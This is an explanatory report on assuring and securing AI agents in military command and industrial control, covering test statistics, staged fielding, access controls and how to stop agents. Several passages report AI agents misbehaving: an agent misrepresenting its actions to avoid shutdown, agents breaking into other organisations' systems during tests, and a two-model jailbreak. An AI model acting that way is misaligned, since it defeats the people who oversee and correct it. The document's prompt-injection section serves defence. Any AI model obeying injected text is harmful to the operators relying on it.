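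In another scenario, an agent maintains the operating picture for a group of warships. It carries over its inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which. Suppose at 2 a.m. it guesses that a faint contact is a fishing boat. The officer who takes over at 8 a.m. may see a fishing boat on the display and assume someone identified it. The software version is the one testers approved, so nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the memory would restore the tested state but also remove the continuity the navy wanted.

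In the study's planning scenario, the agents for supply, strikes and intelligence collection can each produce a sound plan based on a different timetable, and testers who checked each agent separately would find nothing wrong. For example, the supply agent might have a brigade crossing a river on Tuesday while the strike agent has it crossing on Wednesday.

These scenarios are invented, and Richard and colleagues did not test any system, but some experiments support their reasoning. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, a series of changes drained a vessel even though each change passed the checks. Richard and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker tried to obtain unsafe output from two language models. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by combining them. The experiment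 shows that safety tests on separate models can miss what the models do together, although it involved a deliberate attack rather than a command system.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "the system is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims and identify methods that could provide evidence for each.

| Group | Claim | Methods | Main difficulty |
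|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agent has a defined mission and operating conditions | Sampling scenarios from the declared conditions, as developers of automated cars do | An enemy can create conditions that nobody declared |
| | Testers can recognise a bad sequence of actions even if the final answer looks right | Reviewing each step; checking the order of actions automatically | People are slow and AI judges are unreliable |
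| | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | Permission rules enforced when the agent calls a tool | A broad mission goal is hard to turn into a rule |
| Stability | Testers can tell a real change from random variation | Repeating a task from the same starting state | A good average can hide unstable cases |
| | They can trace a change to its cause, and tell a justified change from drift | Replaying runs; altering one memory at a time | Few systems record where each memory came from |
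| | Corrections reach everything that relied on the wrong information, in time | Tracing dependencies; rolling back decisions | Harm can build up before every copy is corrected |
| Composition | Evidence about each agent is re-established for the group | Testing the whole group in different arrangements | Possible combinations multiply quickly |
| | Testers can observe and characterise the messages between agents | Distorting messages on purpose; structured handovers | Suitable protocols are still emerging |
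| | They can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread | Planting known faults at handovers | Checks may pass a well-formed message that is false |
| | They can detect new abilities or goals that emerge in the group | Monitoring the group's behaviour over time | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

Richard and colleagues think four kinds of claim could be supported if the methods mature: a bounded mission, correct sequences of actions, rules that software enforces, and measured variation between runs. Enforced rules have the strongest support because they restrict an agent however it reasons. They work best for precise limits, such as "no strike order without a recorded approval", but following them doesn't show that an approved strike is wise.

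Checking sequences of actions is less dependable when the checker is a language model. In one experiment the study cites, researchers raised an AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90% by changing the agent's stated reasoning but not its actions. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend such judges for exploring results and choosing which cases people should examine, but not for certification.

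Present methods can only partly explain why an agent's behaviour changed. A replay can reproduce a recorded run in isolation, but only the interactions that the recorder captured. Researchers have altered an agent's memories and compared it with a copy that had none, which can show that a memory caused a change in behaviour. Evidence about groups of agents is even weaker. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a buyer would learn almost nothing from a single before-and-after comparison.

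The study has other limits that a buyer should consider. Richard and colleagues read only public documents, so they may have missed classified programmes that have already solved some of these problems. Formal policies may also omit what experienced testers do in practice. The researchers found their dozen or so interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the proposed methods come from preprints or other industries, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

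They also did not assess supervision, although they list it among the eight assumptions. Assessing it requires experiments with human operators, which their 240 practices did not cover. It also requires a stable measure of the system's performance, because testers need to know how reliable a system is to judge whether an operator trusts it too much. Even if a vendor supported all ten claims, the buyer would still lack evidence that human approval works.

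### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a buyer wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of an agent's proposed targets is a protected site, such as a hospital. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 trials.

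Showing that the failure rate is below one in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes 29,956. A limit of one in 1,000 takes 2,995, which would mean about 94 days of continuous running if each trial were a 45-minute simulation, as in DASH 2. Allowing one failure raises that number to about 4,740 trials. Testers have to set the number of trials and allowed failures beforehand, because if they keep restarting until they get a clean run, a bad system will eventually pass.

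A good system can also fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent. Suppose testers run 300 scenarios ten times each. They have 3,000 results, but if the scenario largely determines whether the agent fails, they have learned about only 300 situations. They can claim only that the failure rate is below about one in 100, not below one in 1,000.

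The trials must also resemble real use, which is difficult when an opponent can choose the conditions. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of cases that involve a decoy and never fails otherwise. If 1% of the test cases involve decoys, it fails in one in 2,000 tests, which is within the limit. If an enemy then puts decoys in half of all cases, the failure rate rises to one in 40. Testers therefore need separate results for the conditions that an enemy is likely to create.

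### Safety integrity levels and 3,400 years

Industry has worked with much stricter limits for decades. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, for example, a valve cutting the steam when a sensor detects overheating. The general international standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries. Both use safety integrity levels, from 1 to 4, to set how reliable a safety function must be. For functions that operate continuously, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

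With no failures, the test time needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by that rate:

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

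Together, a thousand identical units could complete the 30 million hours in about three and a half years. Makers of simple parts such as relays can collect evidence this way because they sell many units that do the same job. A thousand AI agents with different memories and tasks are not identical, and a fault in their shared model would be in all of them from the start.

Many safety functions act only on demand, for example when a tank overheats. For these, level 3 requires a chance of failure below one in 1,000 per demand, which 2,995 successful demands would be enough to demonstrate. Engineers can trigger a shut-off valve on purpose, and each test closely resembles a real emergency because the valve receives the same signal. But an agent that interprets a whole plant rarely faces exactly the same situation twice.

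Engineers also reach low failure rates by combining parts. If two independent shut-offs each fail once in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in a million. But if 5% of each shut-off's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, they fail together about once in 20,000. Two copies of a language model that check each other's output probably share far more than 5% of their failures. It is better to pair a language model with a temperature switch, like the simple backup in the Simplex design, than with a second language model.

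Repeated testing is only part of the evidence for conventional safety software. Software faults are present from the start, unlike the wear in a valve, and appear whenever the right conditions arise. The standards therefore prescribe how developers must specify, write, review and test the code, with stricter methods at higher levels. Reviewers can check a short shut-off program line by line against its specification, but they can't do this for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI fault correction as "not recommended" for levels 2 to 4.

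### AI supplements to the safety standards

In January 2024, ISO and IEC, which publish most international technical standards, issued ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements that a product could be certified against. It divides AI technology into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods to fill gaps in those standards, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that affects one indirectly.

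The agent that changes the tank's set point affects safety indirectly, because poor choices could make the safety system act more often. Suppose the shut-off fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and the tank overheats once in ten years. The tank then overheats without being shut off about once in 1,000 years. If the agent causes the tank to overheat once a year, the rate rises to about once in 100 years, even though the shut-off is unchanged. An owner who says that the AI "is not part of the safety system" should still measure how often the safety system has to act.

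ISO and IEC have been turning this guidance into requirements in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in draft in 2025. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. If a vendor claims in 2026 to conform to it, the buyer should ask which part and version the vendor means, and who checked. Conformity with the 2024 report would mean little, since that report contains no requirements.

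### When someone changes the model

Replacing an agent's model invalidates most earlier evidence about the agent's choices, because models given the same task can behave very differently, as Drinkall's models did. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude from its contractors' products creates this problem for Maven. Tests of functions that used Claude are weak evidence about how those functions will work with another model, even if the screens look identical.

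Some evidence remains valid when the model changes, such as the test results for the software that rejects forbidden set points. The owner has to repeat the tests of the agent's judgement, its response time, and how operators work with it. This is much less work if an assurance case identifies which claims depend on the model.

Owners can plan for minor changes. Richard and colleagues point to medical devices, for which American regulators accept plans that authorise a limited range of modifications in advance. A plant owner could similarly agree that a supplier may update the model if it passes a fixed set of tests and its permissions stay the same. The supplier should not see all of the tests, because it could tune the new model to pass them. The contract should also forbid unannounced changes to a model that the supplier hosts, or the owner won't know when the evidence has gone out of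 date.

### What US military testers require

The US military divides testing by purpose. Developmental testers work with designers to find faults while the design can still change. Operational testers have ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions, and live-fire testers examine how well it survives attack or damages a target.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the general rules for operational and live-fire testing. A companion manual, *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), sets procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including those bought outside the usual acquisition process. Software is therefore not exempt from the manual simply because it was bought through a fast-track process.

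The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) provides separate guidance for developmental testers. In September, the Department of Defense (2025) completed another guidebook on autonomous systems, which also covers Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. On its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the department acknowledges that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively and that the tools are still emerging. For autonomous systems, the Department of War calls for repeated evaluation as their capabilities grow.

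GAO made 13 recommendations for bringing weapons-testing policy closer to what leading companies do. It wants testers to help shape purchasing plans from the start, test plans to develop with the product, and a formal process to keep collecting users' views. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, under which the Navy would make agreements with end users.

The Army's NGC2 network has had this kind of repeated testing. GAO describes monthly exercises with the 4th Infantry Division from August 2025 to March 2026, then a larger rehearsal in May before the July test at Fort Irwin. After the January and February 2026 exercise, the Army's evaluators reported that the radios and satellite links were resilient, but that the exercise had not stressed them to full capacity. They left testing of the network's vulnerabilities and of jammed or intermittent connections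 for later. A buyer who read only that the exercise had "validated key capabilities" could miss that it had not tested the network under the conditions most likely in a war.

The Department of War promises both "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network and delivery on "aggressive timelines". It has not published the tests, the standard for passing or the name of the body that will judge the results.

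### Fewer independent testers

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent check on operational testing. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

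Congress asked for an audit, which GAO published as *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures for the cuts are larger because they count authorised posts, including vacant ones. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, and that the number had risen back to 45 by September 2025. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. The cuts did not cause the whole decline, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled.

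The biggest gap may be in fast-track purchases. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a route for prototyping or fielding equipment within five years. The Army uses that route for parts of its network modernisation. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

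GAO found that the cuts raised the risk of a defective system reaching troops, because the remaining staff cover more programmes, often outside their expertise. It did not find that this had happened. The services still have their own test organisations, as NGC2 shows, but each belongs to the service that wants the system. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the office to oversee middle-tier programmes, and consider whether the department needs its own store of test data instead of relying on a contractor's.

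Outsiders can also see fewer test results than before. In 2026 the office removed its public reports from its website, including reports that had been available for years, and now requires a Pentagon access card to read them. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That risk is real, but the law requires the office to publish its annual reports, and critics in Congress say publication helps get serious faults fixed. An allied government or company considering a system that the US military uses should ask for the test report, because it is now harder to check how the system performed from public sources.

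### Fielding in stages

Some evidence can come only from real use, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a decision that an organisation keeps making. Their recommendations include staged fielding, continued monitoring and an expiry date on evidence. An owner could turn these into a procedure for the tank's agent:

1. Define a bounded mission. The agent may choose set points from 78 to 84 °C for one product, during normal production. Start-ups, shutdowns and other products are excluded.
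2. Run it in shadow. The agent receives live data and records what it would do, while operators run the tank as before.
3. Give it limited authority. Operators approve each change at first. Later the agent makes small changes itself on the day shift, when experienced staff are present.
4. Monitor it. Staff track refused commands, near misses, how often the safety system acts, and changes in the agent's behaviour.
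5. Set an expiry date. The approval lapses after, say, six months, or sooner if someone changes the model, its tools or its mission.
6. Name an owner. One person decides whether to extend the agent's authority, and has the power and budget to withdraw it.

The shadow run may need to last longer than the number of proposals suggests, because consecutive proposals usually concern almost the same conditions. If the agent proposes a set point every 15 minutes, it makes 2,995 proposals in about a month. But if a new situation arises in the tank only once per eight-hour shift, 2,995 situations would take 2.7 years. A more realistic aim is to show that the agent fails in fewer than one situation in 100, which takes about 100 days, and to rely on the enforced limits to make its remaining mistakes harmless.

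Shadow runs also cannot show how the agent responds to the results of its own actions, because operators decide what happens. An agent might make a poor change, misread the result and then make another. The owner can test for this only in a realistic simulator or by giving the agent some control, which is why limited authority is a separate stage. ENEOS followed a similar sequence at its distillation column.

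For monitoring, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system that testers approved and regularly running it on a sample of the live inputs. Suppose the frozen copy and the fielded agent at first choose noticeably different set points for 4% of inputs because of random variation. The owner would then expect about eight differences in a later sample of 200 inputs. If there are 24, the fielded agent has almost certainly changed, and the owner has to find out whether it has learned something useful or picked up a mistake. The copy has to stay fixed because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline.

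When approval expires, the agent should automatically return to giving advice until the owner renews it. Otherwise staff at a busy plant will probably keep using the agent as before. The same applies when a new agent joins a group, since evidence about the old group no longer describes the one in use. Richard and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how much change should trigger a new test or a withdrawal. The owner has to pick a threshold before fielding and revise it with experience, because after a problem appears it is easy to set the threshold just high enough that the problem doesn't trigger it.

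### The cost of waiting

Testing delays useful systems, and people may die or lose a war in the meantime. Hegseth made this argument in November 2025 when he said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", as Military Times reported. On this view, slow purchasing shifts risk to soldiers, who have to fight with older equipment.

Fielding a system before it is fully tested can save more lives than waiting. Suppose a system would save two lives a month and a full test takes six months, so waiting would lose 12 lives. Suppose also that a hidden defect would kill 40 people, and the test has an 80% chance of finding it. If the defect exists, testing saves 32 lives on average. Waiting therefore saves lives overall only if the chance of such a defect is above 12/32, or 37.5%.

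Staged fielding improves this trade-off. If the system runs in shadow for two months and then provides half its benefit for four months under tight limits, the delay leads to eight deaths instead of 12. If the stages are just as likely to find the defect, and the limits prevent it from killing anyone in the meantime, staged fielding is worthwhile when the chance of a defect is above 25%. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be much less certain. Programme offices and vendors tend to know more about expected benefits than about defects nobody has looked for, so they are likely to overstate the harm from waiting.

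Fielding a system early is easiest to justify when the need is urgent, the existing alternative is poor and people can quickly reverse the system's mistakes. A tool that suggests convoy routes during a war may meet these conditions after a few weeks of shadow running, since a driver can turn back. A system that proposes targets doesn't meet the last condition, because nobody can reverse a strike. If commanders still decide to field such a system early, they can restrict it to a narrow set of targets, keep the independent checks and set a short expiry date, none of which requires a full test.

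## Securing the shared layer, stopping it and working without it

An owner can restrict a system to a narrow set of targets, or have its approval expire on a fixed date, only if software enforces those limits on every agent. In a unified system, the shared control layer enforces them. The layer is also a single point of attack, and everyone who relies on it needs a way to stop it and to work without it.

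### Four controls for every agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the fullest official advice on securing AI agents. Six cyber-security agencies from five English-speaking countries co-wrote it. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

Each agent needs its own identity, backed by cryptographic keys that no other agent uses. The organisation keeps a register of approved agents and their keys, and the layer rejects any agent or key that is not on it. If two agents share a password, anyone who steals it can act as either, and an investigator cannot tell which agent opened a valve.

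Each agent should also have only the access its task needs. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to every file on a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. To prevent this, the layer has to check the permissions of both the person asking and the agent.

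The layer should record each action in a log that no agent can alter, and hold any request to delete a log until a person approves it. Even a complete log can be misleading, because an attacker who takes over a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate. The agencies therefore suggest using several independent monitors to compare the agents' reports with the system's own logs.

Finally, an agent's permission should expire when the job ends, and the organisation should be able to withdraw it sooner. The layer has to check permission at every action, because an approval that was right at the start may be wrong an hour later. The agencies recommend one central point that decides each request. That suits an office, but a ship that lost its link to the central point would lose its permissions unless it carried a local copy. The agencies' guidance does not cover lost communications.

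The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One of the six agencies, the NSA, is part of the Department of War, which launched Agent Network a month after the guidance came out. The guidance is not binding, and the department may have controls that the agencies would accept, but a vendor who claims to follow it should have to explain how a command-and-control task counts as low-risk. The agencies do not oppose AI in general, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting it for cyber security, while warning that failures can cascade between connected agents.

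### Text that changes what an agent does

Most conventional programs keep their instructions separate from their data. If a stock-control program reads the word "cancel" in a supplier's letter, it stores the word as text rather than treating it as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives its orders, the documents it looks up and the results from its tools as one body of text, and has to infer which parts to follow. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it, such as in an email, a maintenance note or a web page, may therefore be able to change what the agent does. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

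Developers can rank sources by how much the agent should trust them, and filter out text that looks like an instruction. The agencies say controls on inputs can only partly reduce such risks. It is safer to assume that hostile text will sometimes succeed, and to work out what the agent could then do with its permissions.

Using separate agents for reading and acting limits the damage hostile text can do. One agent might read reports from fuel depots and pass on only a depot number and a quantity, with software rejecting anything else. A second agent, which can order deliveries, would never see the reports. A hostile sentence in a report could not reach the second agent, but a false quantity could, so the quantity still needs a check against another source.

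Limits also have to hold when nobody is attacking. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

### What one breach exposes

Joining data makes a breach more damaging because an intruder gets more at once, and the combined data may reveal more than the separate pieces. Fuel deliveries, bridge repairs and leave rosters may each reveal little, but together they could show where and when a brigade will attack.

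The number of ways in matters as well. Take ten separate systems, each holding a tenth of an organisation's data and each with a 2% chance of a breach in a year. On average, the organisation loses 2% of its data a year. If it joins the data and lets an account on any of the ten systems reach everything, the chance that an intruder reaches all of it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

The average loss is now nine times larger, assuming that the ten breaches are independent and that a breach exposes everything the account can reach. A single layer can also be easier to defend, since one good security team can watch it more closely than ten small teams could watch ten systems. To bring the average loss back to 2%, that team would have to cut the chance of a breach at each entrance to about 0.2%. Restricting each account to the data its user needs would achieve this more reliably, and the organisation would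 keep its shared data.

### The Army's memo on its NGC2 prototype

The US Army found in 2025 that an early version of its new network, NGC2, lacked several of these controls. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo dated 5 September, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." He added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Reuters saw the memo, and BNN Bloomberg carried its report as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

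Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the platform did not log what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessing. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetectable access, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

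Anduril, which led the work, called the memo an outdated snapshot and said developers had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of their work. Palantir said its own platform had no vulnerabilities. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce security problems.

These replies do not contradict the memo. Palantir answered only for its own software, while much of the criticism concerned the whole platform and other companies' applications. Anduril's reply is plausible because the system was a prototype, which Anduril said was working in a field test eight weeks after it won the contract. But that fast development is also the most likely reason for the gaps. Access controls and logging are harder to add once dozens of applications depend on a platform without them.

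By August 2026 the Army was describing a stricter practice. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that the platform now connects more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. According to the official who oversees the modernisation, each application undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the operational environment. Security teams then keep scanning it in use. Army Cyber Command has assessed the network's defences alongside the tests, and the Army says it has excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements. In one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated.

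The quarantine shows that the Army can now watch what applications do, which is a good answer to the complaint about unchecked applications. It answers the other two complaints less well, because the officials' remarks to Axios do not establish whether the platform limits users by clearance or logs their actions. A buyer could check both by logging in as a junior user, trying to open a file that the user should not see, and then looking for the attempt in the log.

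Security also has to be usable. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division testing the network, said that an earlier version made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves and riding in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors replace this with a single login and further checks that run in the background. Soldiers who cannot log in under fire will probably share an account or leave a tablet unlocked, and actions will then be logged under the wrong person's name.

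### Stopping an agent in four steps

Switching off an agent does not stop everything it has started. For example, a resupply agent may have begun sending fuel to the wrong brigade. By the time a staff officer notices, three trucks are on the road, twelve more orders are waiting in the transport unit's system, and the stock records are wrong. Stopping it takes four steps:

1. Withdraw its permissions. The layer cancels the agent's credentials and those of any subordinate agents it has created, so none of them can issue new orders.
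2. Halt queued actions. The twelve orders are already in another system, which will carry them out unless someone holds them.
3. Recall or hold equipment. Someone tells the three drivers to turn back or to wait somewhere safe.
4. Restore a known state. Staff save a copy of the faulty agent for investigators, then return its memory and settings to a version from before the fault.

Staff should withdraw the agent's permissions before they clear the queue, or the agent can fill it again. But if equipment is about to cause harm, someone should hold it immediately while a colleague deals with the agent.

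After staff restore stock records from a backup, someone has to check the depot before the next planner relies on the figures. If the backup dates from 6 a.m., for example, the restored records will still include fuel that left the depot at 7 a.m.

An organisation should time the whole sequence, including the telephone calls. If the transport unit releases a truck every two minutes and it takes ten minutes to reach the person who can hold the queue, five more trucks will leave.

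Stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. An agent can also misunderstand an instruction to stop. The stop mechanism therefore has to act directly on credentials, queues and equipment, through a route that still works when the shared layer fails.

A stop control is also a target, because an enemy who could halt every agent in a force would do so just before attacking. One way to reduce the danger is to let any operator stop a single agent but require two people to stop all of them. Automatic stops also need care. The software that quarantined the Army's application acted before anyone knew whether an intruder had compromised the application. Acting that early is sensible in a test, but in a battle a false alarm could remove a tool that soldiers need.

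### Where "off" is safe

Stopping the AI is different from stopping the equipment it directs. In many plants an operator can safely stop both, but other systems have to keep running after the AI is stopped.

| System | If the equipment also switches off | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Heated tank | The liquid cools, and the owner may lose a batch | Switching off is usually acceptable |
| Reactor that generates its own heat | Cooling stops and the reactor may overheat | Stop the feed and keep the cooling running |
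| Drone in flight | It falls | Return, circle or land, depending on fuel and what is below |
| Power grid | Supply falls short of demand within seconds | Local controllers keep the generators running |
| Ship under missile attack | It cannot defend itself | The crew fights with local controls |
| Software that proposes strikes | It makes no more proposals | Leave it off while staff plan by hand |

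The grid leaves the least time. Generators spin in step with the frequency of the supply, which is 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning machines give up some of their stored energy and slow down. At first, the frequency falls at a rate of about

normal frequency × shortfall / (2 × *H*),

where the shortfall is a fraction of the system's full output and *H* is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply that output. If *H* is 4 and an operator shuts down an AI together with the tenth of the generation it was directing, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.1 / 8 = 0.625 Hz a second. It reaches 49 Hz, where European grids start to disconnect customers automatically, in 1.6 seconds. Reserve power would slow the fall in practice, but no person could respond in that time. If the generators' local controllers take over instead, the operator loses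 the AI's savings and customers keep their power.

The six agencies advise setting agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is good advice for the software they have in mind, such as an agent that processes payments. For an aircraft or a grid, stopping the agent has to mean switching to another controller that is already running, like the simple controller in the Simplex design.

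Two parts of one military system may need opposite defaults when a headquarters loses its AI. Software that proposes attacks can stop, because no attack follows. Software that tracks incoming missiles should keep supplying tracks if it still works, while the crew decides when to fire. Anyone who proposes one "kill switch" for everything has probably not considered this difference.

### Working through lost communications

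An agent cannot refer a question to headquarters when an enemy is jamming the radio. Each unit or site needs a fallback mode that it can enter by itself and that staff have prepared before the link fails.

Preparation starts with orders given in advance. A surveillance drone might have orders to continue for two minutes after losing its link, then climb to look for a signal, and after ten minutes fly home. Such orders need an expiry time and conditions. An order at noon to attack vehicles crossing a bridge may be sound, but by evening the vehicles could belong to an ally. Weapons therefore need stricter rules than cameras, and many should have orders not to fire after losing their link unless a person on the spot decides to.

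Local authority has to be equally clear. Someone at each site should know that they are in charge once the link has been down for a stated time, which decisions they may make, and which have to wait. The site's copy of the permissions has to reflect this, or the software won't recognise the new commander's authority.

The common operating picture also goes out of date. An enemy column that moves at up to 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position after 20 minutes, an area of about 300 square kilometres. A screen that still shows the column as a sharp symbol at its old position is more dangerous than a blank one. Displays should show the age of each report and widen the area of uncertainty as the report gets older.

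Manual operation is slower, so a fallback mode needs a list of tasks to drop. If a control room handles 60 tasks an hour with AI and 12 without it, staff should know before a failure which 12 matter most. They also need tools that don't depend on the shared layer, such as paper maps, local gauges and a radio. These are cheap, but someone has to maintain them.

Drills show whether these measures work. A good drill cuts the link without warning, so that people can't prepare for it, and records how long they take to notice, who takes charge, and how many essential tasks they complete. Some drills should last a whole shift, because batteries, notes and patience run out after the first hour.

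Returning to the network can cause new failures, so staff should agree rules for rejoining as well:

1. Check the identity of each device and user again, because an enemy may have captured a tablet during the break.
2. Send the local log to the centre before accepting new orders.
3. Cancel any order that expired during the break, so that old instructions do not all take effect at once.
4. Settle conflicts, for example if the centre and the unit both promised the same tanker aircraft.
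5. Return control in stages, starting with tasks that people can easily reverse.

Staging also protects the layer from a rush of simultaneous requests like the one that prolonged the AWS outage.

### What the Army's tests have stressed

Connectivity problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform during the July exercise at Fort Irwin, where simulated units added to the network's traffic. Others, still learning to use their tablets, kept maps on whiteboards as a backup. Axios does not attribute the connectivity problems to jamming or report how long they lasted.

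The whiteboards are encouraging because those soldiers could have carried on without the network, but they were using skills they learned before NGC2. A soldier who joins in 2030 may never have kept a map by hand, so the Army will have to teach these skills through drills rather than rely on habit.

The larger gap is jamming, which the Army's evaluators had left for later tests. Public accounts of the July exercise show that soldiers worked through ordinary faults, but that is weak evidence of how they would cope with an enemy who jams the network for hours. "It's ready but not done," Ellis said of the platform. An allied army considering the same design should ask for results from a trial in which the opposing force chose when and how long to jam.

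### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An organisation can also lose part of its system because of a dispute with a supplier. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms and ended with the removal of Claude, the language model that many of Maven's users relied on.

Anthropic had supplied classified networks since June 2024. Thubron reports in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* that the company described its two limits, on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as narrow and said they had not affected any government mission. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's final offer.

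Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose. It argued that surveillance and autonomous weapons have many grey areas, and that the military cannot settle each case with a private company. One official said a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected in an interview that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

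A commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's lawyers to decide whether a weapon counts as fully autonomous. But a supplier may decide what it is willing to sell, and the Pentagon could have declined the terms before it built Claude into its systems. Michael's remark about the model also applies beyond Anthropic, because every developer trains its models to respond in some ways and not in others. A contract for "all lawful uses" therefore does not guarantee that a model will perform all of them, and only tests of the model can show whether it will.

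On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do any business with it, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. But Amodei said in a statement quoted by Shepparton News that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

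On 27 August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the administration's broader restrictions, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on the company by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling also stands, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic could still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to hear the case.

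### Seven months to remove one model

The Pentagon took just over seven months to announce that it had stopped using Claude. On 10 September, about two weeks after the phase-out was due to end, Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

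On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also cites several people who said the department was still using Claude a week earlier, including for operations against Iran. Multiple sources said it was embedded in Maven. This conflicts with Michael's account. He may have meant that the main Maven functions had moved while some users kept access to Claude, but this is not clear from either account. The sources are anonymous, and Michael had reason to present the move as quick and easy.

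Palantir agrees that the change is complete. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Maven now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with published weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He also said the change had not disrupted operations, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Neither he nor the Pentagon has published a comparison of the old and new models on military tasks. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. These impressions are useful, but a faster model may still make more mistakes.

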